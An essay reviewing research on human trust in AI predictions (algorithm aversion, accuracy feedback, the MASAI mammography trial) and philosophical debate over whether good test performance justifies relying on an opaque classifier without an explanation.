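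Whether people should give so much weight to 20 cases depends on where the cases come from. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so the feedback was only weak evidence against the stated 90%. The held-out test had covered 500 people, so if the 20 cases came from the same population, pooling the results would lower the estimate only to 89.6%. But if the new cases might differ from the test cases, it makes sense to give one's own observations more weight.

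In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 events. After participants saw it get only 55% right, it no longer made a detectable difference whether they had been told at the start that its accuracy was 60% or 90%. This seems reasonable, because a model with 90% accuracy would do that badly on 20 events less than once in 10,000 tries.

The third experiment is the closest to the one Jacovi and colleagues propose. The researchers showed 1,042 people a model whose accuracy on the first 20 events was 55%, 80% or 100%, but whose later predictions were the same for everyone. People followed the later predictions more often if the model had done well earlier, whether they had been told its accuracy was 50% or 90%.

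Yin and colleagues also looked at why trust changed. In the first experiment, even people who were told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it get 80% right agreed with it more often afterwards. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so most had just learned that it was more accurate than they were. For someone choosing between their own answer and the model's, that comparison is more useful than knowing whether the model met expectations. But people didn't always act on it. When a model with a stated accuracy of 90% got only 55% right, people who had done even worse did not follow it significantly more.

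A screen reported the model's accuracy, so participants didn't have to work it out for themselves. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) varied whether an image-detection system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over several rounds, and detected no significant effect on the trust that about 150 participants reported. Larger differences in accuracy are easier to notice. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, and people trusted the more accurate classifiers more.

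### After seeing an algorithm make a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a less sensible response to experience. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

Some participants first saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, some saw the results of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's true rank earned a dollar.

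The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five of the paper's studies. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

This seems to conflict with the rise in trust that Yin and colleagues found after feedback. One possible reason is that their participants saw a single percentage, whereas Dietvorst's saw the model's errors on individual students. Dietvorst's participants also had to use the model for all ten forecasts or none, while Yin's could overrule it on any case. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

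Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Logg and others in which people gave more weight to predictions about music and romance when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a person. A general dislike of algorithms therefore can't explain the results, and watching an algorithm fail seems to matter.

The finding that trust is sensitive to errors has held up better than any exact figure. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and report that trust drops quickly after an AI system makes a mistake, especially on a task that people consider easy. The review does not retest the 2015 result, and direct replications of Dietvorst's or Yin's experiments with current language models are hard to find.

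### Guessing from a few answers

The user of a language model often has no test score for the task at hand. She tries a few questions and guesses what else the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a model's performance in use then depends on these guesses:

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here $t(x,f(x))$ is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if not, and $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of the user's questions to f that are x. People choose what to ask each model, so $h$ can change with the model, whereas an ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model.

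A more capable model can therefore be less accurate in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A's user notices its limits and gives it ten arithmetic problems, which it gets right. B's user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it ten problems of each of the three kinds, of which it gets 20 right and ten wrong. B's accuracy in use is 67%, compared with A's 100%, although B can do everything A can. B's user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as it easily could in medicine.

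Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks to find out how people make such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, they sometimes went wrong. After seeing a Llama model correctly work out which position a footballer was playing, people became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

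Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict these changes of mind, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight other models. They then scored how well those expectations matched the models' real answers. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users willing to rely on a model that is probably right, but lowest (0.379) for users who need to be 99% sure. The much weaker Alpaca scored highest for the second group, at 0.392. They conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

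The evidence for this conclusion is weak. If b is a user's confidence in an answer, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for each question is

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The researchers then divide the average by the highest possible value for that model. For the cautious users, α is 99, so the result is almost entirely the average of 1 − b over the model's wrong answers. People's estimated confidence in those answers was therefore a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, within a point or two of each other.

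Dividing by the highest possible value also removes almost all of GPT-4's advantage from making fewer mistakes. Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of questions and another on 60%, and people act on about 60% of the wrong answers from each. Per 100 questions, they will act on about 12 wrong answers from the better model and 36 from the worse one. The experiment shows that people misjudge where models succeed, but it doesn't show that they would have been safer with Alpaca.

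Other experiments suggest why people misjudge this. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat an AI system's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the system is bad in general. That inference would be fair for a person, but an AI system may fail at something a child can do and still be excellent at harder work. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes their summary of a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among its unhelpful answers, those less similar to the expected answer reduced users' trust more, although they were no less informative than the others.

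*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted other people's choices substantially better than they predicted a generative AI system's choices. This supports the idea that experience with humans is a poor guide to AI behavior, though the experiment tested predictions of choices rather than of whether answers would be correct.

### Stated trust, reliance and risk

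People can say they trust a system and still not use it. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best rush-hour route but takes her usual road anyway. In their model, people weigh their trust against the perceived risk before deciding whether to rely on a system.

Everett and colleagues describe the reverse in a study across several cultures. People said they trusted AI advice on moral questions less than human advice, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after receiving either. A clinic that only asked its doctors how much they trust the classifier could therefore misjudge how often they follow it. In Yin's experiments, however, reported trust and switching showed the same pattern.

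Because trust requires risk, Jacovi and colleagues object that an experiment without it doesn't measure trust at all. By that standard, the evidence is thin:

| Experiment | What participants did | Most money that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory studies | Chose whether a model or a person would make their forecasts | $10 |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online studies | The same | $1 |
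| Yin and colleagues, some participants in the first experiment | Decided case by case whether to switch to the model's answer | $4 |
| Yin and colleagues, all other participants | The same | None |
| Vafa and colleagues | Estimated how likely a model was to be right | None |

Yin and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between participants who could earn a bonus and those who couldn't. But a wrong answer cost only ten cents, and the researchers caution that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently.

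### Presenting results so that people rely on the right answers

Suppose the clinic's doctors are 85% accurate on every kind of mole, while the classifier is 99% accurate on seven out of eight moles and 60% accurate on the rest. Doctors who always follow the classifier will be right 94% of the time. If they follow it only on the moles it is good at, they will be right 97% of the time, but if they follow it only on the others, they will be right 82% of the time. They can't reach 97% by raising or lowering their trust equally for all moles.

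*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes the goal as appropriate reliance, in which people follow correct advice when they are wrong and ignore incorrect advice when they are right. The paper reports that people with AI help can outperform people alone, but that it is still difficult for the two together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

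Telling people only a system's accuracy does little to align their trust with its performance. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a program's help. Any statement of the program's accuracy made them trust its predictions more, even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. Also explaining the 50% figure as a frequency almost eliminated its effect. In a later experiment in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), an accuracy statement and written guidelines did not significantly increase trust. But people were selective in the way that matters, trusting the program's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones.

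Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they learn how good they are at the task. They also recommend telling users how uncertain a result from a few cases is, and what data the developer used to train and test the model. These suggestions fit the study's findings, but Yin and colleagues did not test them. The clinic could also show each doctor her own accuracy beside the program's for each kind of mole, since an overall comparison would only tell her which is more accurate on average.

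Another approach is to change what advice people receive. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* cites a system by Noti and Chen that gives advice only when it is likely to help, which can improve people's decisions. It also cites a proposal by Dreyfuss and Hoong to make an AI system's signals coarser to allow for users' biases. A classifier might report "high risk" instead of 83%. With either method, users depend less on their own sense of where the system is weak, but the designer has to know its weaknesses.

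People don't reliably discover a system's mistakes by questioning it, either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who discussed a question with a language model were more accurate than the model alone. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model's guess was wrong, but in at least 12 of these the discussion helped little. In four of those 12, for example, the participant seems to have entered the opposite of the answer they intended.

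The clinic can compare ways of presenting the results by having its doctors classify stored photographs before and after they see the program's answer. It should count switches from a wrong answer to a right one separately from switches from a right answer to a wrong one. If a new display adds the same number of each, the doctors trust the program more but are no more accurate.

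## Whether good performance is enough without an explanation

Even if the classifier had been right about every mole it ever assessed, it could still be wrong about every mole from tomorrow on. The philosopher David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century about all reasoning from the past to the future. The sun has risen every day so far, but it doesn't logically follow that it will rise tomorrow. We can't justify such reasoning by pointing out that it has worked before, because concluding that it will keep working is itself an inference from the past to the future.

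An explanation doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction. Someone who understood exactly how a cancer classifier works would still have to assume that next year's cancers will look like this year's.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is a mathematical result related to Hume's problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and a learner has seen the right answers to m of the inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ ways of assigning answers to all the inputs fit what the learner has seen. For each remaining input, each of the k answers appears in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these assignments.

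If five of ten moles have been diagnosed as cancerous or benign, there are 32 possible combinations of diagnoses for the other five. The first of these five is cancerous in 16 combinations and benign in 16, so any answer a program gives about it is right in half of them. More generally, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that all classifiers perform equally well on average across every possible distribution.

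Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that without some assumption about the world, there is no reason to choose the algorithm that did best on cases kept out of training over the one that did worst. This conclusion seems to undermine the use of such tests to choose between algorithms.

This is consistent with the guarantee for a fixed model tested on a random sample. The theorem holds the observed moles fixed and varies the diagnoses, while the guarantee holds the diagnoses fixed and varies which moles the tester draws. If the tester draws five of the ten moles at random, a program that is wrong about five of the ten would get a perfect score in only one of the 252 possible draws, whichever five it gets wrong.

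The two ways of counting lead to different expectations only for someone who considers every combination of diagnoses equally likely. This is a very strong belief, though it may sound neutral. For a population of 100,000 moles, it means being more than 99% sure, before any test, that the program's accuracy is between 49.5% and 50.5%. Someone who believed this would have to dismiss a score of 94% on 2,000 photographs as a coincidence with a probability below one in $10^{400}$.

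The theorem shows that no learning method is guaranteed to find a good program in every possible world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that many methods take a set of assumptions as an input, and that a method can be justified relative to those assumptions. The clinic is buying a finished program, so it doesn't need a guarantee about the method that produced it. It can look at the test result, although that result applies only to the population the tester sampled.

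### Most samples resemble their population

In 1947 the philosopher Donald Williams offered an answer to Hume. Most large samples from a population resemble it, so the large sample that somebody happens to have probably does too. Höltgen proves a version for predicted probabilities. Take a finite population of predictions, and let the calibration error be the average prediction minus the share of predicted events that happened. The samples of size d whose calibration error exceeds the population's by at least $\varepsilon$ make up at most this share of all possible samples:

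$$\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2)$$

The same bound applies to samples whose error is too low. Suppose the classifier's predicted risks are 20 percentage points too high on average. At most about 10.5% of samples of 200 patients would show an error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. Few large samples would therefore make this classifier look well calibrated.

Höltgen doesn't claim to have solved the problem of induction. As with the urn of moles, the clinic can't draw at random from patients it hasn't seen yet. If next year's patients differ from its past ones, the past patients will be a misleading sample, however rare such samples are.

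### A bias towards short programs

Suppose an unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the rule $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits the same three observations and turns 0 into −352. This simplifies an example that Ebtekar and colleagues use to show that learning requires an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others before seeing any evidence.

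According to Ebtekar and colleagues, neither learning from earlier problems nor evolution explains this preference, because the counting argument applies to a series of problems just as it does to a series of cases. They imagine a population of creatures that contains every possible rule in equal numbers. Each day, only the creatures whose rule gives the right answer survive. After three days, the survivors do no better than chance on a new question, because the rules that fit the first three answers are evenly split on the fourth.

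Their own proposal builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from the 1960s that combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Let $\nu_i(x)$ be the probability that program i assigns to the data x, and $w_i$ its weight. The combined probability is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)\;\ge\; w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

If a predictor's loss is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened, then the combined method's total loss exceeds program $i$'s by at most $\log(1/w_i)$. For a program with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the difference is at most 1,000 bits, which over a million yes-or-no predictions averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction.

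A program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to the information a predictor already has, so a few commands that download a medical database count as a short program. They argue that this is the only known explanation of where a general inductive bias could come from, and that researchers will need it to explain why modern AI systems do well on new cases.

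No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that AI systems approximate it as preliminary. Solomonoff induction is also guaranteed to do well only relative to other methods. If next year's diagnoses followed no pattern, it and every realistic rival would do badly, so Hume's problem remains. If the theory is right, it would help explain why training tends to find programs that work on new cases. The clinic can learn from a held-out test whether training found such a program, even if nobody can explain why.

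### The case for relying on performance

Everyone has to assume that the future will resemble the past in some way. Given that assumption, process reliabilism implies that a good record can be enough to justify relying on a system, even without an explanation of how it works. On this theory, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. For example, people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood how eyes work.

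Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) applies the theory to computer simulations. A calculation is opaque to people who cannot access and check all of its steps. If a program does a billion multiplications for each photograph, a person checking one per second would need about 32 years to check the work for a single photograph. If justification required such checking, nobody would be justified in believing the result of any large calculation.

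They conclude that the justification has to come from outside the calculation. Under their view, computational reliabilism, developers should verify the software and compare its results with reality, in addition to the good record, varied tests and expert support mentioned earlier.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. In 2016 two researchers trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It reached an AUROC of 0.954, where 1 is perfect. As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

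Durán argues that they still had no justification for judging from someone's face that he is a criminal. The check with shuffled labels suggests that the network hadn't just memorised noise, but it can't rule out a shortcut. If the two groups of photographs came from different sources, for example, the network could have learned to recognise the source, and shuffling the labels would have destroyed that pattern too.

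The example also shows that computational reliabilism requires more than a test score. Durán counts research practice and the scientific community's judgement as signs of reliability, alongside technical performance. A user who follows this advice needs to know something about faces and crime, though not how the network works, and the trust is still extrinsic.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

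Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. In an influential 2019 article, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medical AI should be judged in the same way as drugs. As Ratti and Zuchowski summarise his argument in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, medical knowledge is often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", but doctors can still establish that a drug works by giving it to a random half of the patients in a trial and comparing the results. London concludes that the same kind of evidence should be enough for a classifier.

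The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden provides evidence of this kind. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each breast X-ray. For a random half of the women in the trial, software first rated the risk of cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, this rating determined whether one or two radiologists read the X-ray, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

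In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, January 2026) gives the latest results, which concern interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between a screening that missed them and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates for 105,934 women. The other figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention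 Organization on cancer screening* and the medical reference service epocrates.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but that difference isn't statistically significant. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a gap chance could easily produce. The trial gives good evidence for a weaker claim, that AI support doesn't let substantially more cancers through.

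This evidence is stronger than a test score in two ways. Randomisation made the two groups alike except by chance, so the difference in detection very probably came from how the X-rays were read. The trial also measured what happened when radiologists used the software, whereas a test of the software alone can't show whether doctors make better decisions with it. But at least one radiologist still read every X-ray, so the results don't justify letting the software read X-rays without a radiologist.

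### What patients and applicants are owed

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a program's prediction, and can prove that such predictions are right 90% of the time. She may still feel wronged if nobody can tell her why she was refused. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020), Smart and colleagues argue that reliability alone doesn't morally justify a decision. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), Vandenburgh cites them when describing the moral expectation that decisions affecting people's lives should depend on the right features of each case, and that someone should be accountable for those decisions.

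Vandenburgh replies that such considerations can't replace an account of when an algorithm's answers deserve belief, because moral criticism of algorithms often rests on doubts about how well they work. But the moral objection doesn't depend entirely on those doubts. The applicant needs to know the reason for the bank's figure so she can contest a mistake or, if the figure is correct, improve her chances, whereas a patient with a suspicious mole mainly wants the right diagnosis. The objection therefore seems stronger for loans and prison sentences than for medical diagnosis, and it shows that being right is only one of the contracts people may want a system to keep.

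### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh's own objection is that a reliable program may not give its users knowledge. The example is a program that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers got the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, which differed in how much space they showed above the patient's shoulders. The program learned to use that space as a clue. Vandenburgh argues that even if the program is usually right in practice, its users don't know that its answers are correct.

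The argument relies on two cases from philosophy. In the first, a stopped clock shows 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. Her belief about the time is justified and true, but she doesn't know the time. In the second, one company runs 80% of a city's buses and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The bus probably belonged to that company, but it seems wrong to hold the company liable without evidence about this crash.

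On a popular account, the belief about the clock lacks safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, but the person would have believed it was 8:14 even if she had looked ten minutes later. Vandenburgh concludes that users should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its answers are correct, which requires the algorithm to be right for the right reasons and to stay right when circumstances change slightly.

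One reply is that testers can check for safety with invariance tests, without understanding the program. If cropping the space above the shoulders changed the program's answer for 30 of 200 X-rays, the answers for those 30 patients weren't safe. On this view, relying on the wrong features matters because it leads to wrong answers in realistic circumstances, as reliabilists have always said.

Another reply is that knowledge is too high a standard for many decisions. A clinic may order a biopsy when a classifier puts the risk of cancer at 5%, without believing, let alone knowing, that the patient has cancer. Vandenburgh defines trusting an algorithm as treating its output as sufficient for belief, so this clinic wouldn't count as trusting the classifier. The objection has more force when a doctor sends a patient home because the classifier's output was "benign", since that ends the investigation.

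### Reliability near the case at hand

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman takes a position between global reliability and safety. As Grote and colleagues summarise it, a process has to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the present ones, but the range of those circumstances must be large enough that a right answer isn't an accident. The classifier's 94% average therefore wouldn't justify believing its answer about a kind of mole on which it is only 60% accurate. But a program that is very inaccurate on children's moles can still justify a belief about an adult's.

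This seems closer to what a patient wants to know, but someone has to decide which cases are similar, which raises the reference class problem again. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) offers a measure that could help. Pizzochero and Ratti trained networks to detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue from a Dutch hospital. The average AUROC was 0.98 on new images from that hospital and 0.94 on images from another.

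For one network, they then measured how far each of the second hospital's images lay from its nearest training images in the network's internal representation, where images that the network treats alike lie close together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance to the ten nearest training images was 0.11 when the network's answer was right and 0.19 when it was wrong.

The distances for right and wrong answers overlap considerably. A clinic that rejected every answer with a distance above 0.21 would lose a tenth of the right answers and catch fewer than half of the wrong ones. The measure also depends on which cases the network treats as similar. A mole classifier that relies on ink marks might place an unmarked melanoma among the benign moles, where it would look like a familiar case.

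### Whether the argument is circular

Grote and colleagues raise a different problem for computational reliabilism. The view relies on the judgement of experts and the standards of a field, so it assumes that the field already knows how to judge machine-learning models. But machine learning often disrupts those standards. For example, people disagree about how much weight judges should give a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Grote and colleagues suggest that computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose what it is supposed to provide, a better understanding of how far machine-learning models can justify beliefs.

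The circularity is easiest to avoid when the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program. In the MASAI trial, for example, whether a woman developed an interval cancer didn't depend on whether radiologists approved of the software. Doctors' use of a program can also be tested against such outcomes. Ferrario and colleagues propose that one sign of a reliable team is a record of cases in which a person and an AI system together did better than either did alone. They treat reliability as a matter of degree, so no single sign has to settle the question.

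The objection is much harder to answer when there is no independent outcome to check the system against. If the only check on an essay-grading program is whether teachers agree with its grades, its measured reliability can be no better than the teachers' standards. If the teachers start adjusting their grades to match the program's, agreement will rise even if the program hasn't improved.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

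Ratti and Zuchowski accept that AI researchers can learn from drug trials, but not that a test that works for drugs must also work for AI. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs even though drugs are opaque, so the fact that AI systems are also opaque doesn't show that trials will work for them. The comparison suggests a research strategy for AI but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

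They also point out that, besides showing that a molecule works, drug research gradually establishes the dose, timing and types of patient for which the benefits best outweigh the risks, and the limits beyond which the drug is no longer useful. This makes the drug reliable under those conditions and lets doctors judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trials.

Ratti and Zuchowski propose collecting equivalent information about AI systems: who should use the system, on what equipment, with what kind of data, for what purpose, and how well it performed under those conditions. The mole classifier's approved conditions might include a particular type of camera and a doctor trained to use the program. A clinic with a different camera would then know that the 94% might not apply.

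None of this requires explaining how the classifier works, so London's main point still holds. But the clinic can't tell from a list of conditions which departures from them matter. Doctors face the same difficulty with drugs, and knowing the mechanism sometimes helps. Suppose the kidneys remove a drug from the body, and its trials included nobody with kidney failure. A doctor who knows how the drug is removed can predict, without trial evidence, that the usual dose will build up to a dangerous level in a patient with kidney failure.

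### Whether an explanation adds evidence

An explanation of a classifier can provide evidence in the same way. Grote and colleagues describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but instead detected snow in the background. Anyone who learns this can predict that it will misclassify a husky in the snow, even if the test contained no such picture.

To see how much an explanation can add, suppose the clinic thinks there is a 20% chance that its classifier relies on ink marks. On unmarked skin, the classifier would be 70% accurate if it relies on them and 93% if it doesn't, so the clinic should expect an accuracy of 88.4%. The company's score of 94% can't improve this estimate if the classifier would have scored 94% either way.

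Now suppose an explanation method highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced the answer. It highlights ink for 90% of the programs that rely on ink, and wrongly does so for 10% of the others. If it doesn't highlight ink, the chance that the classifier relies on ink falls to about 3%, and the expected accuracy rises to 92.4%. If it does, the expected accuracy falls to about 77%. A method that produced an equally convincing picture for every program would leave the estimate at 88.4%, although the doctors might feel more confident.

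Sceptics can ask how the 90% and 10% figures were obtained. Grote and colleagues note that leading explanation methods can be wrong, disagree with one another and be deliberately fooled. To find out how often a method is right, someone has to test it on programs whose faults are already known. The clinic's trust in the explanation would then be extrinsic too, because it would rest on the method's record in those tests.

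Defenders of computational reliabilism therefore tend to treat explanations as at most an extra check on plausibility. If a program has done well on data representative of the clinic's patients, its score already includes the effect of any shortcut. Once somebody suspects that the program relies on ink, paired photographs with and without ink test for this more directly than any explanation. This reply is convincing for faults people have thought of, but an explanation is most useful when it reveals one nobody had considered, such as reliance on the snow behind the wolves.

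The kind of explanation people have in mind also matters. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most successes of machine-learning models on new cases depend on patterns the models were already fitted to. They compare this with general relativity, which correctly predicted how much the sun would bend starlight. That prediction rested partly on physical principles that Einstein hadn't derived by fitting such observations.

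A neural network usually has no comparable principles about its subject. Learning that the mole classifier uses the borders of moles wouldn't by itself give the clinic a reason to trust it with new kinds of patient. The clinic would also need to know from medicine that irregular borders are a sign of cancer in those patients too.
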